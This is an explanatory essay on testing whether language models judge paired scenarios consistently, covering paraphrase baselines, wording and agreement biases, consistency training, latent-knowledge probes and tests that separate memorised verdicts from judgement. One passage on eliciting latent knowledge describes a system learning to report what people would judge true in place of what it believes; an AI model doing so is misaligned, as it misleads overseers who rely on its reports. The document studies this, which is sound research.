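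Both explanations lead to the same conclusion for a tester who only wants to know whether a model's answers depend on the wording. The difference matters more to anyone trying to fix the problem, because a model that recalls facts unreliably may need reference material, but that material may not stop a model from leaning towards "no".

Forcing a choice was not the main cause. Arcuschin and colleagues let models answer "N/A" if neither answer was clearly right. The rate then fell to 4.76% for Claude 3.5 Haiku but only to 12.81% for GPT-4o mini, and it rose slightly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning, from 1.84% to 2.01%.

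Small rates need more caution. The researchers estimate that about 2% of their pairs, or roughly 97, were still ambiguous after filtering. Several models had fewer than 20 flagged pairs in total, so ambiguous questions could account for many of those. Some pairs were also flagged by chance. When the researchers collected 100 replies per question for the flagged pairs of eight models with low rates, only 76% of the pairs on average still met the criteria. Such a drop is expected because the most extreme results in noisy data include some that were extreme by luck. A tester who finds a striking gap in one pair should therefore collect new replies for that pair before reporting it.

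### Questions of value

Unlike comparison questions, many paired hypotheticals have no correct answer. In *VAL-Bench*, Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) tested whether models take a consistent position on controversial issues, whatever that position is. They used a model to turn sections of Wikipedia articles about controversies into about 115,000 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair begin "Explain why" but assume opposing views. In one pair, one prompt asks the model to explain why it believes sweatshops are bad for workers overall, and the other asks it to explain why it believes they are a necessary and even beneficial part of economic development.

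The model answers each prompt separately. Another model then reads both answers and scores their agreement from −2 to 2, and Gupta and colleagues convert this score to a scale from 0 to 100. A model would score highly if it condemned sweatshops in both answers, defended them in both, or stayed neutral in both. Two refusals count as full agreement, and a single refusal gives the pair a score of 50.

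Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the variation between models to refusals. But if we use their figures to recalculate each model's score on only the pairs where it refused neither prompt, the scores change little.

| Model | Score | Prompts refused | Score without refusals (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 68.8 | 30.3% | 70.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 6.7% | 69.3 |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 42.9 | 1.5% | 42.5 |
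| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 0.1% | 24.5 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 19.5 | 0.1% | 19.4 |
| GLM-4.5 Air Base | 7.4 | 0.1% | 7.3 |

Claude Sonnet 4 said it lacked information in response to 24% of prompts, so these replies may still have raised the Claude scores.

The judging model made consistent models look less consistent than they were and inconsistent models look slightly more consistent. On pairs that Gupta and colleagues had constructed to agree, human annotators gave an average score of 99 and the judge gave 82. On pairs from a model that nearly always argued for whatever view the prompt assumed, the scores were 3 and 8. The judge also received both answers together, so Gupta and colleagues ran it with the answers in each order and averaged the results.

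A low score is harder to interpret than a contradiction about the Ajay River. A model asked to explain why sweatshops are beneficial may argue for them only because the user asked it to. Its two answers are then weak evidence of how it would answer an open question. Gupta and colleagues told the models to answer honestly and used the words "you believe" in the prompts, so there is some reason to expect the model's own view. But a model that helped both sides equally well would score close to zero here, even though Anthropic's test of political bias rewards models for doing this.

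An open question would avoid some of this difficulty. A tester could write two scenarios about a factory, changing only the country where it operates, and ask in a fresh context for each whether a clothing company should keep buying from it. Neither prompt would assume an answer. The tester could then estimate the squared gap between the two sets of recommendations, just as for Daniel and Danielle.

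## Why separate answers can differ or agree for other reasons

Asking about Daniel and Danielle in separate contexts stops a model from adjusting one verdict to match the other, but a difference between the two dismissal rates is not yet evidence of a double standard. The answers may rest on different assumptions about the situation, or they may change with almost any change of wording. Equal rates do not establish consistent judgement either, because a model that gives the same answer in every case will also produce them.

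### Details the scenario leaves out

The scenario leaves out how long Daniel has worked at the shop, how old he is and whether he has stolen before. A model may fill these gaps differently for Danielle. If it treats her as a new part-timer and him as a senior cashier, the cases no longer differ only in gender, and the same standard could lead to different verdicts.

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, describe this problem in simulations of shoppers. They chose 40 grocery and household products and gave each one eleven prices, from zero to twice its regular price. Each prompt mentioned one price and did not indicate that it was part of an experiment. When they asked GPT-4o mini to fill in missing details, it assumed at higher prices that the customer had also paid more last time, that a competing product cost more and that the product would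 keep for longer.

Gui and Toubia then asked whether the customer would buy the product. In a survey of about 1,000 Americans, willingness to buy fell as the price rose. The model's simulated customers at first became more likely to buy as the price rose, then less likely. This initial increase appeared even when the researchers left out the price of zero, which is rare in real shops.

Their explanation is that the prompt can express two questions. The first is what a customer would do if an experimenter set the price and changed nothing else, which statisticians write as P(buy | do(price)). The second is what customers do when they come across that price in the market, written P(buy | price). In ordinary markets, prices vary along with competitors' prices and much else, so the two questions have different answers. A model that receives the same prompt for both cannot answer both correctly,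 however capable it is.

A tester who changes "Daniel" to "Danielle" faces the same ambiguity. If the model is more lenient with Danielle because it assumes she is new, the manager still gets different advice because of her name. A tester who only wants to detect whether the name changes the advice can count that difference, but it would not show that the model applies a harsher standard to men.

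Gui and Toubia's remedy is to tell the model in the prompt that the price was chosen at random from a stated range and that each customer saw only one price. The revised prompt reduced the average error in predicted purchase rates in every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the error fell from 0.53 to 0.40. The revision also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers, which may account for some of the improvement.

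This remedy is a poor fit for paired hypotheticals. If the tester stated in the prompt that the employee's gender was chosen at random, the model would learn that the same case exists with a woman in it and that gender is under test. The model could then harmonise without seeing Danielle's case, by choosing a verdict it would be willing to give either employee. Gui and Toubia could use the survey answers to check that their remedy helped, but a tester has no independent record of how the model judges Daniel.

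The alternative is to state the important details in both versions, such as that the employee has worked there for two years and has a clean record. But a model may then give too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions, an effect known as focalism. When Gui and Toubia stated a competitor's price in prompts about Coca-Cola, the simulated customers bought the drink whenever it cost no more than the competitor's and never otherwise. Real shoppers are less attentive to competitors' prices. In another test, the researchers gradually increased the number of facts about each customer from 14 to 30. The predictions improved at first and then got worse.

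Stating a few details that a manager would normally mention is therefore better than listing everything. A tester can find out which details to state by asking the model, in separate fresh contexts, how long Daniel and Danielle have probably worked at the shop. If the guesses differ, both scenarios should state the same length of service. Writing several versions of the pair, such as one where both employees have two years' service and another where both have ten, makes the result less dependent on any single choice.

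### Comparing the gap with a change of wording

Even if the model imagines the same situation both times, it may be reacting to the changed words instead of the changed gender. Yang and colleagues propose a paraphrase baseline to check for this. The tester rewords one case without changing its meaning, measures how much the answers shift, and checks whether swapping the critical feature shifts them more. Their gender swaps in medical exam questions changed answers about as often as harmless paraphrases did.

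Suppose a model recommends dismissing Daniel in 80% of replies and Danielle in 65%. If it recommends dismissing Daniel in only 66% of replies when his case says "removed 50 dollars from the till" instead of "took 50 dollars from the till", rewording changes the rate about as much as gender does, so the 15-point gap is no reason to think that the model is especially sensitive to gender. A single paraphrase could be unusual, so the tester needs many pairs and a paraphrase for each. The squared-gap estimator works for both the gender and the paraphrase comparisons.

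The paraphrase should change about as much text as the swap does. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, paraphrases that altered 5% of the text changed 6% of the answers to a question about whether a patient could manage at home, while those that altered 60% changed 14%. Swapping a name and a few pronouns will therefore seem to have little effect when compared with a paraphrase that rewrites half the scenario.

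Comparing two sets of replies to the same prompt measures only the randomness in the model's answers, so it cannot replace a comparison with paraphrased prompts. Yang and colleagues showed this by re-examining an earlier study of medical advice. The edits to 100 patient descriptions swapped the patient's gender, removed it, or added hesitant or colourful language. Two Llama models answered three questions about each description, which gave 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14 of them, the answers changed by more than repeated sampling could explain, but 12 of those 14 changes did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase. The researchers also ran 120 tests against the paraphrase baseline, using five measures. Only 5 were significant, all involving colourful language in the smaller model.

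A real effect can be detectable even when it changes few answers beyond the baseline. Yang and colleagues also asked models whether 4,472 short biographies described a professor or a nurse. When they swapped the gender in a biography, Qwen3-32B changed its answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase. But changing a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average. (Log-odds are a scale for probabilities, on which a drop of 0.5 takes a 50% probability to about 38%.) The model usually gave one answer such a high probability that a shift of this size did not change which answer it chose. The effect was detectable because the gender swap consistently pushed answers in the same direction, whereas rewording should push them in different directions in different biographies.

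A tester should therefore report the average difference with its sign as well as the squared gap. A null result against the baseline means only that the test found no special sensitivity to gender. Yang and colleagues point out that a paraphrase may change the meaning slightly, which makes the baseline too large and real effects harder to detect. If a model is erratic enough, a gender effect of 15 points can go unnoticed among the effects of rewording. The manager may still get different advice about Daniel and Danielle, as well as different advice whenever the description of either is reworded.

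### How the question is worded

Some earlier evidence on wording was reassuring. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, put about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to models including Llama 3 and GPT-4o. Larger models were at least as consistent as human participants, both across paraphrases of one question and across related questions. They were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. Whether to dismiss someone over 50 dollars is arguably closer to the controversial topics.

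Changing the form of the question can have much larger effects. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), a study of how models interpret the ordinary meaning of words, tested 15 models on 138 scenarios, each asked in nine forms. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of scenario and model, the model gave both possible verdicts across the nine forms. One differing answer was enough for a combination to be counted, but some of the shifts were large. In two Llama models, adding a negation to a question about whether the model agreed changed the rate of one verdict by about 45 percentage points.

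The labels on the cases can also affect a model's answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on models, cites an experiment on moral dilemmas in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. Lin recommends checking whether different versions of a question designed to measure the same thing give similar scores, which psychologists call parallel-forms reliability.

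Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, report that many models say "yes" more often when a yes-or-no question invites agreement. Replacing a word with its opposite, which should reverse the answer, was especially likely to cause contradictions. Some of these tendencies were present before the developers trained the models to follow instructions, and that training did not fully remove them.

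A question's phrasing also affects how often models agree. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested 106 models by adding short tags to suggestions about choices with no right answer, such as what to call a cat. Ending a suggestion with "maybe?" instead of "right?" raised agreement in 103 of the models, by 27 points on average. Compared with a neutral question, Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often after "right?" and 14 points more often after "maybe?". *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compared generations of GPT, Claude and Qwen models. In all three families, early models agreed more often after "right?" than after a neutral question, and later ones agreed less often.

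When the manager asks about both employees in the same words, these effects can hide a gap but not create one. If "I should let them go, maybe?" raises agreement to nearly 100% for both Daniel and Danielle, the test will not show a difference between them. Running each pair with several wordings reduces this risk, provided that the tester uses every wording for both employees.

### Habits that look like agreement

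An answer can be very stable even when there is nothing to judge. *Low-Cost Assays* asked 44 models to pick any word. "Serendipity" made up 41% of all answers, and 27 models gave it at least once in four tries. Similarly, in a paired test, a model that habitually answers "no" or gives everything a middling score would treat Daniel and Danielle identically without having considered the theft.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for a habit of this kind, sending each question in a separate request. Most of the questions were about legal texts. He concludes that the models tend to answer "no" in English however the question is phrased, but he found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

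Braun's English results include a pair of opposite wordings, such as "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Agreeing with a claim rules out disagreeing with it, so a model with no preference for "yes" or "no" should, on average, answer "yes" to half of these questions. The percentages below come from his counts for 3,394 English items.

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree" | "Yes" overall |
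|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

On this check, four of the five models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o has almost no preference. Braun reached a different conclusion because he compared each count of "no" answers with how often the model chose the second option in a neutral question, but for the "disagree" wording, "no" corresponds to the first option. Either way, the models' answers depended on the wording as well as the text. Llama 3.3 70B must have said it both agreed and disagreed with at least 30% of the items.

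Asking whether to keep each employee, as well as whether to dismiss them, would show whether the model favours one word. The control case of the employee sent to buy supplies would show whether it favours one verdict. Scores also need checking, because a model that rates every offence as 5 or 6 out of 10 for seriousness will always give Daniel and Danielle similar ratings, whether or not gender affects its judgement.

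### Does consistency go with competence?

Consistency might be a sign of better judgement even if it does not prove that a model has a sound standard. In a blog post, Caspar Oesterheld describes a small preliminary experiment on this question. He wants to make models better at philosophy, where it is hard to reward correct answers because experts disagree on questions such as whether insects are conscious. They agree much more readily that two wordings of one question deserve the same answer. A computer can also easily check whether the answers match, so consistency might serve as a reward in training.

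Oesterheld used a dataset called LMCA, in which models score written critiques on conceptual topics. He had models produce 398 slightly reworded critiques and approved each one by hand. He then collected 20 to 40 scores for every wording. If x and y are a model's average scores for two wordings of a critique, its inconsistency is

average of (x − y)² ÷ variance of its scores across the whole dataset.

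He estimated the squared differences with the same correction for random variation as the study of surrogate goals. Dividing by the variance keeps a model from appearing consistent just because it gives everything nearly the same score. For example, a judge's scores for two wordings might typically differ by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its scores for all critiques have a standard deviation of 0.03. Its inconsistency is 0.0004 ÷ 0.0009, or about 0.44. If another judge's scores typically differ by 0.1 between wordings but have a standard deviation of 0.3 across all critiques, its inconsistency is 0.01 ÷ 0.09, or about 0.11, so it is more consistent by this measure.

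Oesterheld measured competence by a weighted rate of errors in ranking pairs of critiques. He correlated this error rate with inconsistency in three sets of judges, so a positive correlation means that more consistent judges made fewer errors.

| Judges compared | Number | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 32 | 0.38 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5 Nano with different prompts | 116 | 0.24 | 0.0095 |
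| Claude Haiku 3 with different prompts | 105 | 0.03 | 0.78 |

The comparison of different models leaves out one Qwen3 model, which was about ten times as inconsistent as the next worst. Including it lowers the correlation to 0.19, which is no longer significant, although the rank correlation stays at about 0.35. GPT-4.1 Nano was among the most consistent models, and Oesterheld takes this as a sign that the relationship cannot be very strong. A commenter on the post objected that larger, more capable models are generally more consistent, which could explain the correlation even if consistency itself is not useful.

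That objection applies less to the results for GPT-5 Nano, because the model stays the same and only the prompt and temperature vary. These results are also more relevant to the proposal, since choosing the prompts that make a model most consistent is a crude form of training for consistency. But a correlation of 0.24 means that inconsistency accounts for only about 6% of the variation in errors. Both measurements were noisy, which tends to weaken a correlation, so the true relationship may be stronger. The Haiku 3 results are incomplete because Anthropic retired the model before Oesterheld could collect more data.

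Oesterheld also points out that a judge can increase the variance of its scores by using 0 and 1 more often, which may make it look more consistent on his measure without improving its judgement. This matters little when the measure is only used to describe a model, but it would matter more if a developer used it as a reward, because training would favour such shortcuts.

### Training a model to agree with itself

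Developers can already train a model to give the same answer to different wordings. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does this without using correct answers. The method gives the model between 4 and 15 wordings of each item and identifies the answer given to more than half of them. Training then makes that answer more likely for every wording and pulls the less confident answer distributions towards the more confident ones. The method skips items with no majority answer.

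On 11 datasets, agreement between wordings rose by 11.6% on average, and F1, a measure of accuracy, rose by 8.9%. When the researchers tested models on datasets they had not trained them on, agreement improved in 64 of 80 combinations of training and test data.

Accuracy probably rose because the majority answer was usually right, but the method does not ensure this. If a model wrongly gives the answer "dismiss" to six of ten wordings, training will push it towards giving that answer to all ten. Researchers can notice the mistake afterwards on a dataset with known answers, but they have no known answer for checking a verdict on Daniel.

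Training models to answer pairs such as Daniel and Danielle alike would make a paired test less informative, even with separate contexts. In an invented example, 95% of models that apply an even standard pass the test, as do 30% of those that do not. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model applies an even standard by about three (0.95 ÷ 0.30). If developers train all the models to answer such pairs alike and 90% of the second group now pass, the ratio falls to less than 1.1, and a pass is almost no evidence of an even standard.

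Training may have made the model treat men and women alike in general, in which case the equal treatment is real and the manager benefits from it. But the model may have learned to do so only in short, tidy scenarios that resemble the training pairs. To find out, the tester would need cases that look different, such as a long email from a manager in which the theft is one of several problems.

### Looking for consistency inside a model

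The weakness of consistency as evidence also appears in attempts to find out what a model knows from its activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method called contrast-consistent search. It turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe, which is a simple formula applied to the activations, then gives each text a probability of being true. Call these p⁺ and p⁻. Without any correct answers to learn from, training adjusts the probe to make

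[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

as small as possible over many questions. The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from giving every text a probability of 0.5. The method relies on the idea that few features of a model other than truth would meet these conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can meet these conditions, even one unrelated to truth. Suppose a probe sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when a question has an even number of letters, and does the reverse when the number is odd. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so both terms are zero for every question. The probe gets a perfect score but detects only whether the number of letters is even.

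Their second theorem covers imperfect probes. Replacing p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ for any set of questions reverses the probe's answers to those questions but leaves its score unchanged, given a small correction that makes the second term symmetrical. Choosing which answers to reverse can therefore make any probe give any pattern of answers with the same score.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a simple formula could express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments. In one, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes should have separated positive reviews from negative ones, but their accuracy fell to chance, and many separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In another, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion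 instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers note that these probes may only have detected whether the last word of the text matched Alice's.

Contrast-consistent search also gave much the same answers as a standard statistical method that ignores consistency, so consistency seems to have contributed little to the search's earlier successes. Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist in more sophisticated methods, because a capable model can represent other people's beliefs, which can be as consistent as its own knowledge.

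Later work has largely supported this expectation. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced a method that searches for labels that are logically consistent and predictable from one another. It did no better than chance when the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. They meant the test to be impossible, since the model had no information about this preference, but the result confirms that consistency alone does not reveal which standard the tester has in mind.

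Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of such methods on harder data. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, most methods detected the statements' political leaning instead. No method was reliable across the tests. Combining several predictors, or adding training on easier questions with known answers, helped only partly.

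*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) responds to the objection that a search for coherence could settle on any consistent set of false beliefs. It argues that a model already knows a great deal from its training text, so most false beliefs will fit badly with the rest. This is a fair reply about conspiracy theories or the number of letters in a question. It is less convincing about a prejudice common in the training text, which would fit well with much of what the model has learned.

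Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study a related difficulty with training a system to report its beliefs honestly about things people cannot observe. They point out that the system may naturally learn to give answers that people would judge true, which are not always the ones it believes.

Equal dismissal rates for Daniel and Danielle also have several possible explanations. Any rule that ignores gender would produce equal rates, including "dismiss everyone", "dismiss anyone whose name begins with D" and "dismiss anyone who takes money without permission". To tell these rules apart, the tester has to change other features too, such as both employees' names or whether they had permission to take the money, and check whether the verdicts change when they should.

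## Telling judgement from memory of familiar scenarios

A model may give consistent, sensible verdicts in fresh contexts because its training text included the case and the verdict most people reach. Researchers call it memorisation when a model answers from that text instead of judging the case described.

The risk is greatest with famous pairs. In the trolley problem, a bystander can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Most people would pull the lever but not push the man. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports that seven of eight models endorsed pulling the lever, while one declined to choose, and that most of them opposed pushing the man. It concludes that the models reproduced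 the moral weight people give to personal force and intention.

Philosophers and psychologists have written about the lever and footbridge versions of the trolley problem for decades. A model trained on their work may weigh the details of each case, but it could also recall the verdicts without weighing anything. Asking about each case in a fresh context does not prevent this, because a fresh context removes only the earlier conversation and not what the model learned in training. The tester may still get two remembered verdicts that together look like a principled distinction.

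GPT-4o can recall the trolley story from the problem's name alone. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) analyses 1,000 replies to a prompt that named the problem without telling the story and asked how many people would die. Many replies gave the standard numbers of one death if you pull the lever and five if you do not. But 303 replies gave a clear yes, 207 gave a clear no, and most of the rest declined to answer. Variation in a model's verdicts therefore does not rule out recall of the story.

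Daniel's theft is less famous, but stealing from a till is a common example of misconduct at work, so a model could also recall a usual verdict for him and Danielle.

### A two-by-two test

To separate recall from judgement, a tester needs a case in which they lead to different answers. For example, the tester can keep the trolley story but say that the five people on the main track are already dead. Pulling the lever now kills someone and saves nobody. A model that recalls the usual verdict will still pull the lever, while one that judges the case will not.

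A wrong answer here could have another cause, such as a general failure to notice that dead people cannot be saved, so the tester makes the same change to an unfamiliar story. In this story, water from a failed sluice gate is about to flood a tunnel with five workers inside, and an engineer can divert it into a second tunnel, where it will drown one worker. In the changed version, the five workers have already died. Each of the two stories has two versions, and the tester runs each of the four prompts in a separate, new context.

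| Scenario | If the model recalls the usual verdict | If the model judges the case |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley, five people alive | Pull the lever | Pull the lever |
| Trolley, five people already dead | Pull the lever | Leave the lever alone |
| Tunnel, five workers alive | No usual verdict to recall | Divert the water |
| Tunnel, five workers already dead | No usual verdict to recall | Do not divert the water |

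The last column assumes that the model thinks saving five people justifies killing one. A model that objects to causing any death would leave the lever alone in both trolley cases, so the change could not reveal whether it was answering from memory. For that model, the tester could make the side track empty, which should change its answer from no to yes.

The invented results below show how often a model recommends diverting the trolley or the water.

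| Story | Five alive | Five dead | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| Tunnel | 90% | 10% | 80 points |

The tunnel results show that the model can respond to the deaths, but it responds much less when the story is famous. The difference between the two falls, 55 points, estimates how much familiarity reduces that response. With 100 replies per prompt, the estimate has a standard error of about 7 points, but a general conclusion would again need many pairs of stories.

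If both falls were large and similar, there would be no sign that familiarity mattered. If both were small, memory of the trolley problem would be a poor explanation, because the model's answers would also have changed little in the unfamiliar story. The model might tend to choose intervention whenever a story offers it.

The same design works for the theft. The reversing change could be that the 50 dollars belonged to Daniel, who had put it in the till by mistake an hour earlier while the manager watched. The unfamiliar story could be about a volunteer at a seed library who takes home a packet of rare seeds. In the changed version, the seeds are her own.

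### How models handle altered puzzles

Early evidence came from stories that psychologists use to test whether someone understands that another person has a false belief. In one, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", so a person who sees only the outside will expect chocolate. In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still answered that the person would expect chocolate.

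GSM-Symbolic, published in 2024, applied a similar idea to a well-known set of school mathematics problems. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, note that common models did worse when the numbers changed and when the problems included irrelevant information. Only changing the numbers tests memory directly, because irrelevant information can make a problem harder even for someone who has never seen it.

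Malek and colleagues altered 97 well-known puzzles so that the answer became obvious. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The solver must decide whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. They cannot, because the three numbers leave different remainders when divided by 3, and every meeting keeps the remainders different. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two colours would both be at zero and have the same remainder. The researchers changed 13 to 15, so that the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off and all turn maroon.

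The models did well on the original puzzles but poorly on the easy versions, where they often reused steps from the solution to the harder original. The researchers call this "reasoning delirium". Models that reason at length before answering had the problem too.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions with different answers. The strongest models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the altered versions, often reciting a solution that no longer fitted. Prompts that asked for structured thinking improved the results, but the models still did worse on the altered versions than on the originals.

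Newer models still have this weakness, though to very different degrees. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 30 riddles and 30 altered versions that needed no trick answer. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. The researchers sent each item in ten separate requests. Average accuracy was 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions.

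The table below covers five of the nine models. The last column shows how many of the original riddles each model could complete almost word for word from the opening, as measured in a further test.

| Model | Originals correct | Altered correct | Originals completed from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
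| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |

About 91% of the wrong answers to altered riddles came from looking for a trick when a plain reading was enough. The scoring was fairly generous, since it accepted unexpected answers that made sense, such as one saying the horse was called Sunday and left on a Monday.

None of the models used extended reasoning, which might have helped some of them. Riddles are also an extreme case, because almost every riddle in the training text has a trick answer. A model may have weaker expectations about a workplace theft. These studies show that a familiar form can override the details of a case, but they do not show how often this happens with moral dilemmas.

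### Is an altered case just harder or stranger?

An altered scenario may be odder than the original as well as less familiar. For example, it is odd to mention that the five people on a trolley track are already dead, and this might confuse a model that would otherwise judge well.

The best control is to make the same change in an unfamiliar story, as the tunnel version does. Malek and colleagues did this for 64 of their easy puzzles. In one, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two different teams met, both switched to the third. Every model did better with the new stories than with the altered familiar ones. Both required the same reasoning, so difficult logic cannot explain the difference. Malek and colleagues conclude that memory of the originals caused at least part of the failure. A new story also changes the wording, which can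 shift answers by itself, so a tester should write several new stories for each familiar one.

Fascendini and colleagues compared models with people. They gave 100 adults six riddles each and excluded riddles that participants already knew. The participants got 50.5% of the originals right and 80.5% of the altered versions, so the altered riddles are easier for people. The models did better on the originals. This is weaker evidence than a comparison within one model, since a question that is easy for people may still be hard for a model.

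The model may also read the change as a mistake. Someone who types "five dead people" may have meant five people who are about to die, and the model might answer the question the user probably intended. The tester can test this by adding that paramedics confirmed the five deaths an hour ago. If the model still recommends pulling the lever, a supposed typing error is no longer a good explanation.

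The tester can also try a change that is just as odd but does not reverse the verdict. Suppose the five people on the main track are alive and the one on the side track is dead. Pulling the lever is now an even easier choice. If the model becomes hesitant or erratic in this version too, the mention of dead people is probably disrupting its answers. If it confidently pulls the lever both in this version and when the five are dead, it is more likely recalling the answer to the familiar scenario.

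### What each control can show

Giving a model a new story with the same structure as a famous one tests whether its verdict depends on the famous details. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), a framework for giving psychological tests to language models, restates the trolley decision as an airplane crash. Its classic version keeps a philosopher's original wording, in which "Mrs. Foot" has arranged for a workman to be on the side track. A model could recognise the problem from that name, which refers to Philippa Foot, who devised it. The airplane version removes such clues. However, a model may still notice that a choice between a larger and a smaller group resembles the trolley problem and apply the usual verdict, so matching verdicts across stories rule out recall of the wording but not of the structure.

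A reversing change can catch both kinds of recall, because the remembered verdict becomes wrong. But a model can pass with very little judgement, just by applying the rule that dead people cannot be saved. Passing this way reveals little about how it weighs one life against five. The tester also has to be sure that the change reverses the sensible answer. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues reworded the puzzle when a model gave an unintended but logically valid answer. For a moral case, the tester could first ask a group of people to judge both versions.

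Altered scenarios can also become familiar. *Misguided Attention* (2025) is a public collection of slightly changed thought experiments, riddles and paradoxes, written to expose models that ignore the change. A model whose training data includes such collections may pass by recalling the answer to the altered version. To avoid this, testers have to keep writing new alterations.

A program can quickly produce many more versions of a familiar scenario than have been published, by filling a template with different sums of money, lengths of service and numbers of people. If a model does well with the original numbers but worse with new ones, it has probably memorised particular answers. But a model can also apply a remembered verdict to new numbers. A model that always pulls the lever will still do so with seven people on the main track and two on the side track. Some of the generated items should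 therefore reverse the answer, for example by swapping those numbers.

Changing the numbers must not make the task more laborious either. Malek and colleagues generated new questions in which models had to count how often certain words appeared in a paragraph. When GPT-4o had to count one word in a short paragraph, it succeeded on every task within five tries. When it had to count six words in a longer paragraph, it succeeded on 30%. Memory of old answers cannot explain this fall, because the questions were new. In a test about theft, changing 50 dollars to 70 adds no work, but replacing the amount with a list of twelve small withdrawals requires the model to add them up.

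Items written after a model's training cut-off, the date when its training text ends, cannot be in that text. They protect strongly against recall of an exact item if the model has no web search and the developer has reported the date correctly. They protect less against recall of a type of case, because a scenario written last week about an employee and a till would still resemble many older ones. Comparing old and new items can also mislead if the new ones are harder.

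The protection ends once the items are public and a developer trains a new model. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) point out in *Separating form and meaning* that OpenAI accidentally included parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of test questions, in GPT-4's training text. In their method, the model rewrites or translates each question during the test, so no fixed second version can leak.

Direct tests for contamination check whether a model was trained on an item. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. In a pilot, they found that 20% was often too little to identify the riddle, while 60% left the model mainly a stock ending to complete, such as "How is that possible?" All nine models completed one popular riddle about an echo almost exactly, which they could hardly have done unless it was in their training data.

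A failure to complete the text is much weaker evidence, because a model can retain a story's solution without being able to reproduce its wording. Qwen3.5 reproduced only one of the 30 riddles almost word for word, but it closely paraphrased many others and did much worse on the altered versions than on the originals.

A model can also have memorised an item without relying on that memory to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each completed 13 of the 30 riddles from memory, but Gemini got 86% of the altered versions right and Claude only 35%. Discarding every riddle that Gemini had memorised would have removed items on which it mostly read the question correctly.

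To see whether memory was related to the answers, Fascendini and colleagues compared how closely each model reproduced a riddle with how well it answered the original and altered versions. When reproduction was one standard deviation higher, the odds of solving the original were 43% higher and the odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower. General ability cannot easily explain this, because a more able model should do better on both. This is a correlation, but we would expect it if models were retrieving the original answer from memory.

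### What shared mistakes reveal

Some of the best evidence for a shared way of judging comes from wrong answers. Suppose a model correctly names the capital of Morocco in English and in German. It may have one piece of knowledge that it uses in both languages, or it may have learned the answer separately from English and German texts. If it names Marrakesh instead of Rabat in both languages, separate learning is less likely, because both sets of texts would have had to lead it to the same error.

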